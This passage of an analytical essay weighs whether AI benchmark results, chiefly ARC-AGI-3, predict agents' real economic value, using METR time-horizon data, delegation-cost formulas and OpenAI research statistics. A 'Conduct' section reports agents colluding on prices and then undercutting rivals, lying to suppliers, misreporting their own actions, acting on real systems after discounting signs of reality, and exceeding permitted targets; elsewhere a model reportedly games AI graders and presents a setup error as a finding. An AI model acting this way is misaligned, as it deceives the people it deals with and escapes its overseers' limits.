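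- **Acting without a prompt.** Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, notes that agents have difficulty doing anything unless somebody prompts them. In a turn-based game this problem can't arise, because the harness asks for the next move as soon as the last one is over. Nobody tells a shop manager that it is their turn.
- **Deciding what to sell.** Luna had to invent a shop that people in one neighborhood would want to visit. No simulation can test this well unless its designers already know what those people want.
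- **Customers who cheat for fun.** The reporters had no interest in cheap snacks. They wanted to see what the agent would fall for, and they were more inventive than most simulated customers.

Andon Labs can add such problems to later versions. It drew on its real deployments when designing Vending-Bench 2, but somebody has to see a failure in reality before they know to simulate it.

The shop is weak evidence of how good agents are at retail. It is a single store, with no similar human-run store to compare it to, and many new boutiques lose money in their first months. From the start, its founders thought a quick profit was unlikely. Luna also began work before Anthropic released Opus 5, so the simulated and real results may come from different models.

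People also made up for some of Luna's weaknesses. They reviewed its recommendation to dismiss the late worker and carried it out themselves. Schäfer writes in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the staff seem content even though the business is failing.

### How much messiness matters

Kwa and colleagues at METR tried to measure how much features like these lower an agent's chance of success. They listed 16 properties that tend to make real work messier than a benchmark, such as a changing environment, irreversible mistakes and a need for real-time coordination, and counted how many each of their software and research tasks had. After they allowed for task length, each additional property lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. The number of these properties explained about a quarter of the variation in success that task length did not.

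An ARC-AGI-3 game has about five of the 16 properties if METR's definitions are read literally. The situation is novel, the player has to seek out information, and the scoring is partly hidden. The other two come from ARC Prize's move count, because moves are a limited resource and wasted ones permanently lower the score. METR's tasks averaged 3.2 properties, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

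By this measure, the games are messier than a typical software benchmark but much cleaner than research. At 8 points per property, going from five properties to nine would lower the success rate by about 32 points. This is only a rough guide. None of METR's tasks had more than eight properties, so the effect may differ beyond that. Kwa and colleagues also chose the properties partly because the models of the time struggled with them, which exaggerates the effect and makes it less reliable for newer models.

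Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required agents to guess a hidden function when every probe counted against them, which is very close to what ARC-AGI-3 tests. Astra's low move counts therefore suggest that agents have improved at one kind of messy work since 2025. The counts are not evidence of how agents handle conditions the games lack, such as a world that changes while the agent is thinking.

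Making a task messier for people may make it easier for an agent. METR took a task about finding a fact in a folder of documents, replaced the file names with meaningless ones, and stopped telling the searcher which report to look in. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the exact name "AR report," missed the file because its name was slightly different, and guessed. With no name to search for, it explored the folder more carefully. This result comes from one task and an old model, but it is a reason not to rely on intuition about which jobs will be hard for agents.

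On tasks that take a person less than an hour, agents' success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the cleaner half of the tasks. Agents may therefore be only a few years further behind on messy work than on clean work.

### From one field to another

Success also depends heavily on the field. METR describes an agent by its time horizon $h$, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert takes) at which the agent succeeds half the time. For a task of length $t$, the chance of success is

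$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2(h/t)}}$$

where $\beta$ says how quickly the agent's chances fall as tasks get longer. It averages about 0.6 on METR's software tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine benchmarks and found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. If an agent succeeds at half of two-hour programming tasks and its horizon for computer use is 50 times shorter, then with the same $\beta$ it would succeed at about 3% of two-hour computer-use tasks.

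That gap is from 2025, when horizons for computer use were roughly two years behind the others but growing about as fast. METR had only one or two benchmarks for computer use, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The general finding is probably more durable, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its comparison included almost nothing on management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

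METR also thinks benchmarks are easier than real work in the same field. People can run and score benchmarks cheaply, so developers can easily train models on similar tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls METR's own tasks "cleaner" than real jobs, which usually involve other people and results that no program can score. It adds that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

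METR published its latest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

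These two tasks are a small and unusual sample of human judgment, and METR's staff may be demanding critics of tests because they design them for a living. But the result matches Epoch AI's experience that agents did best on clearly defined work. The models were also far better than those in METR's 2025 paper, so the weakness on open-ended tasks has persisted despite much progress elsewhere.

### Marcus's objection and a reply

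Marcus called his doubts about Astra's robustness in open-ended real tasks very tentative. He also complained that enthusiasts had received early access to the model while skeptics had not, and that OpenAI had revealed little about how the model works.

ARC Prize did not answer Marcus directly, but its case for the games can be read as a reply. ARC Prize argues that real settings also require an agent to explore and build a world model, and that Astra did both in games it had never seen. An agent that couldn't do this in a game would be very unlikely to do it in a new office, where the rules are harder to discover.

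The reply makes a convincing case that agents need to be able to work out how an environment behaves, but not that this ability is enough. Luna had the basic facts about running a shop, such as the need to buy stock, set reasonable prices and hire staff, but it still ordered too many candles. The models that designed useless tests for METR had presumably been trained on a great deal of writing about how to design good ones. An inability to work out how the environment behaves was not the main problem in either case.

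The autumn's results fit Marcus's prediction, but they don't show that he was right about Astra in particular. He expected it to do best where answers can be checked, "as with other recent models," so he was extending a known pattern. A weakness in judgment is also different from a fragile world model, because an agent could understand a situation perfectly and still choose badly.

ARC Prize could test robustness more directly by adding features of real work to its games one at a time. It could change a rule halfway through, make one action in 20 fail at random, let the game continue while the agent thinks, or add a second player with different aims. People would find these versions harder too, so the test should compare how much agents' scores drop with how much people's do. If Astra's score dropped no more than people's, Marcus's objection would be much weaker. If its score collapsed after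 a single rule change, that would suggest that its models work only in environments that don't change.

### Conduct

Employers also need to know how an agent behaves while it works. An agent that earns a profit by defrauding suppliers is a liability. ARC-AGI-3 can't measure this, because its games have no bystanders to harm and its score depends only on winning in few moves.

Vending-Bench can reveal bad conduct but doesn't penalize it. In the July competition, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price and then undercut them. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than the other models, and lied to suppliers. None of this reduced its bank balance, so it still finished first. Real businesses in the United States can't legally agree with competitors to fix prices, even if one of them secretly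 intends to break the agreement.

Opus 5 may have guessed that it was in a simulation, in which case its behavior might not carry over to a real business. But there is some evidence that agents can behave badly in real settings too. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, reports that Luna made false statements about what it had done and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

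In security tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but the models had access to real outside systems and acted on them. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

An agent playing a benchmark game loses nothing by assuming that it is only being tested, because it always is, but the same assumption could be disastrous in paid work.

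A model can be better at games without behaving worse. An earlier incident prompted OpenAI to build a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task acts beyond the target it has permission to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra is also much better at the games, but OpenAI trained it to be more careful too, so its game skill probably doesn't explain the difference.

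OpenAI designed this test and ran it on its own model. A measured rate of 0% is also weak evidence if the test included few attempts. Even after 100 attempts without a violation, the true rate could be as high as 3%. At that rate, an agent given one such task every working day would commit seven or eight violations a year.

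## From finished tasks to economic value

An agent can finish a job to a client's standard and still cost more than it saves, because somebody has to pay for the agent, check its work and deal with any mistakes the checks miss.

### What delegating a task saves

Suppose a task costs $H$ when a person does it. An employer who gives it to an agent first pays $c$ for the agent and $k$ for checking the result. The work is acceptable with probability $p$, and otherwise the person does the task after all. There is also a chance $e$ that the output hides an error nobody notices in time, which costs $L$. The expected saving is

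$$H - \left[c + k + (1-p)H + eL\right] = pH - c - k - eL$$

If $H$ is $400, $c$ is $20 and $k$ is $60, and there are no hidden errors, delegation saves money whenever $p$ is above 80/400, or 20%. Even an agent that failed three times out of four would save a little. But if 5% of outputs contain a hidden error that costs $5,000, the expected cost rises by $250 per task, and $p$ must be above 82.5% for delegation to save money.

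People make hidden errors too, and an employer who ignores them will delegate too little to the agent. If the person would make the same $5,000 error in 3% of tasks, the expected cost of using the person is $550 per task, and the threshold falls to 60%.

More careful checking can also pay for itself. In the original example, spending $160 instead of $60 on checking would lower the threshold from 82.5% to 57.5% if it cut hidden errors from 5% to 1%. But an agent saves nothing when checking costs as much as doing the job.

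The formula assigns no value to rejected work, but a person can often repair it. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the agents' work on all 11 of its office tasks, so $p$ was zero by its standard. If repairs took half as long as starting over, an employer with the costs above would still save $120 per task before accounting for hidden errors, but would lose $130 after accounting for them. The value of an imperfect draft depends on how long it takes to fix, which the share of requirements met doesn't measure. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI's economic impact lags because meeting 65% of the requirements isn't enough, which is right only for tasks handed over whole.

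### The part a game score can inform

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is a reason to expect a higher $p$ on unfamiliar tasks, such as using software the agent has never seen. It may also be a reason to expect a lower $c$, because an agent that needs fewer actions calls the model less often. ARC Prize uses this to explain why GPT-6 Astra generally cost less to run at higher reasoning settings. In the standard setup, a run at maximum effort cost a little over half as much as one at medium effort.

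The score provides almost no information about the other three quantities. The game checks each level for free, an agent can't complete a level by producing something that only looks right, and failure causes no losses. At work, these quantities can matter more than $p$. In the $5,000 example, raising $p$ by ten points is worth $40 per task, while lowering $e$ by one point is worth $50.

A better game player's work could even cost more to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on the games with the provider adapter, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Mistakes in such work would be hard to spot. This is one writer's summary of mostly negative user feedback, so we can't use it to estimate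 $k$ or $e$.

### What Astra cost per game

Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, and its best run in the standard setup cost about $475. A person gets about 20 minutes per game, so Astra cost more than $1,000 for every hour a person would get to play the same games.

ARC Prize paid its human testers $13 to $18 a game, but they completed only 42% of their attempts on the public games, so each completed game cost roughly $31 to $43. Astra completed nearly every game and cost 8 to 11 times as much per completed game. The real gap is probably smaller, because the semi-private games are harder for people.

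If the agent in the $400 example cost $340 per task, its work would have to be acceptable every time to break even. But what an agent learns about a workplace, unlike its knowledge of a finished game, can be reused. If an agent spent $340 working out a company's ordering system and saved its notes, the exploration would cost $1.70 per order over the next 200 orders.

Whether $c$ is falling depends on what we hold constant. The price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, according to Epoch AI research summarized by Stewart (2026) in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Zhu (2026) estimates in *The Price of Intelligence* that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. The price per completed task, however, stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices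 fell. These findings are compatible because a fixed level of performance gets cheaper over time, while buyers who keep moving to newer models also pay for more reasoning tokens.

In Zhu's paper, removing benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But it moved the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the size of the whole decline. A test can rank models correctly and still give a badly wrong measure of how much better one is than another, which a buyer needs to know when the better model costs more.

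### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published direct estimates of $p$ for its own researchers' work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the improvement may come from choosing tasks that suit agents better.

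The success rate also varied greatly by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A manager who knew only how capable the agents were overall, from games or any other test, could not have predicted this difference.

The same report values the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, put the median at just over $600 a day in mid-August.

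Each OpenAI researcher's agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A tenth of researchers used $23,000 or more a day and another 40% used at least $2,400, so the average was at least $3,260. If the figures cover the same people and month, an hour of agent time cost more than $70 at list prices. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but a customer working this way would.

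Spending measures how much researchers use agents, but not how much value they get from them. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. That is a large share, but the trade was hypothetical, so respondents may have overstated what they would give up. OpenAI staff also criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop."

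Some successful tasks also took a lot of human help. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. $k$ should include the cost of that help, even though these tasks count as successes.

OpenAI's mathematical work shows the damage errors can do. On October 6, the company released a large set of AI-generated results. According to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. Many of the proofs also came in a formal version that a computer can check step by step, and market research and graphic design have no comparable check. Formal checking makes $k$ small and leaves very little room for hidden errors in the proof.

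There is some evidence that finished tasks lead to faster progress. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR had no control group, and benchmark gains still have to lead to something customers will pay for.

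### More code, few more releases

Studies of programmers give a closer look at the gap between activity and value. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output using AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is encouraging evidence about $e$, since a large increase in bad code should have led to more reversals. But developers can also raise the number of changes by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

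Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, and that downloads did not rise to match.

An ordinary bottleneck could explain the difference between coding and releases. If writing code is a share $s$ of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part $f$ times as fast, the number of releases grows by a factor of

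$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/f}$$

A 180% increase in coding corresponds to $f = 2.8$. If coding made up about 36% of the work, with the rest going to things like design, testing and approval, releases would rise by only 30% even if the AI-written code were perfectly good. OpenAI expects the same pattern in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of people's time and limiting progress.

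The download figures are more discouraging because they better reflect what users value. A 30% increase in releases is worth much less than it sounds if few people want the additional software.

### Why benchmarks run ahead of the economy

AI's economic impact has grown more slowly than its benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues, writing for Epoch AI, give three reasons: designers often set a benchmark's difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by human performance, they favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Designers who didn't expect models to do paid work soon would have had little reason to build more realistic and expensive tests.

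ARC-AGI-3 avoids the first problem because ARC Prize measured human players. The second problem applies fully because a program grades every level. Its held-out games reduce the third problem but don't eliminate it, as the small competition systems showed.

The gap between performance on tests and performance at work may be stable. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that models are subject to a "messiness tax" outside benchmarks, which may divide the length of the tasks they can handle by a constant. Performance on real work would then lag behind benchmark performance but improve at the same rate.

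*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark trends imply agents can complete tasks 33 times as long as those they handle inside OpenAI. If that ratio stayed constant, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by about five doublings of task length. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. A widening gap would make it harder to forecast usefulness from test scores. But researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would make the internal figure understate the agents' progress.

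A few benchmarks now include prices. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) collected 100 office tasks that took people 2.32 hours on average, and estimated a market price for each, averaging $6.86. Agents lose points for damage that the user would have to repair. All five models tested were cheaper and faster than people, but the best scored 17.91, while the human baseline scored 27.79.

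At such low prices, the cost of checking can easily cancel the saving. If the checker earns the same hourly rate as the worker, every 14 minutes of checking raises the break-even $p$ by about 10 percentage points. Hiring a checker in a richer country could cost more than the task itself.

The model with the highest average score also didn't necessarily do best on the most valuable tasks. The models tested were mostly cheaper Chinese ones, so the human lead may not hold against the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the difference between average quality and economic value doesn't depend on which models are ahead.

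### Where skill with the unfamiliar pays

Skill at exploring is worth most when a task is expensive for people, the agent can try things safely, and a good result is easy to recognize. Working out how to extract data from an old system that nobody documented is a good example. Paying supplier invoices is almost the opposite. The figures below are invented, but they show how differently the same formula can come out:

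| | Undocumented system | One supplier invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Human cost, $H$ | $2,000 | $10 |
| Agent's cost, $c$ | $100 | $0.50 |
| Checking, $k$ | $50 | $1 |
| Chance of a hidden error, $e$ | 1% | 0.5% |
| Cost of a hidden error, $L$ | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Break-even $p$ | 8% | 65% |
| Value of 10 more points of $p$ | $200 | $1 |
| Value of halving $e$ | $5 | $2.50 |

For an agent that already handles 98% of invoices acceptably, raising $p$ can add at most 20 cents of value per invoice, while halving its hidden errors would add $2.50. An employer should therefore choose an agent for this job by its error rate on invoices. The same reasoning applies to payroll and insurance claims, where an agent that misreads a rule could repeat the mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

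OpenAI staff say agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure, which, like the games, involves trying something, observing the result and revising a guess. In 2026, attendance fell at office hours where teams helped researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Messages in a main support channel also fell. Other changes at the company could have contributed, but a reduced need for help is the sort of value that skill in unfamiliar environments should produce. It also helps that a repair is usually easy to check by seeing whether the experiment runs.

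New software is similar if the agent can practice on a copy. In a live system, employers can limit $L$ by leaving the risky step to a person. Anthropic describes Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken data pipeline, then asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

Research is harder to classify. Exploration matters a lot, and discarding a bad idea early wastes little time. When OpenAI staff discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people, but they said the company's coding agent helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. But a wrong result that looks like a discovery can waste months. Astra produced such a result in Epoch AI's pilot experiment, when it presented its own setup error as a finding.

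Employers can estimate $p$ and $k$ in a short trial by counting acceptable outputs and timing the people who check them. Estimating $e$ takes longer because hidden errors are rare and ordinary checking misses them. If experts recheck 100 outputs in detail and find five serious errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%. In the $5,000 example, the break-even $p$ would be 40% at the lowest of these rates, while at the highest the agent would lose money even if its work always passed the check.
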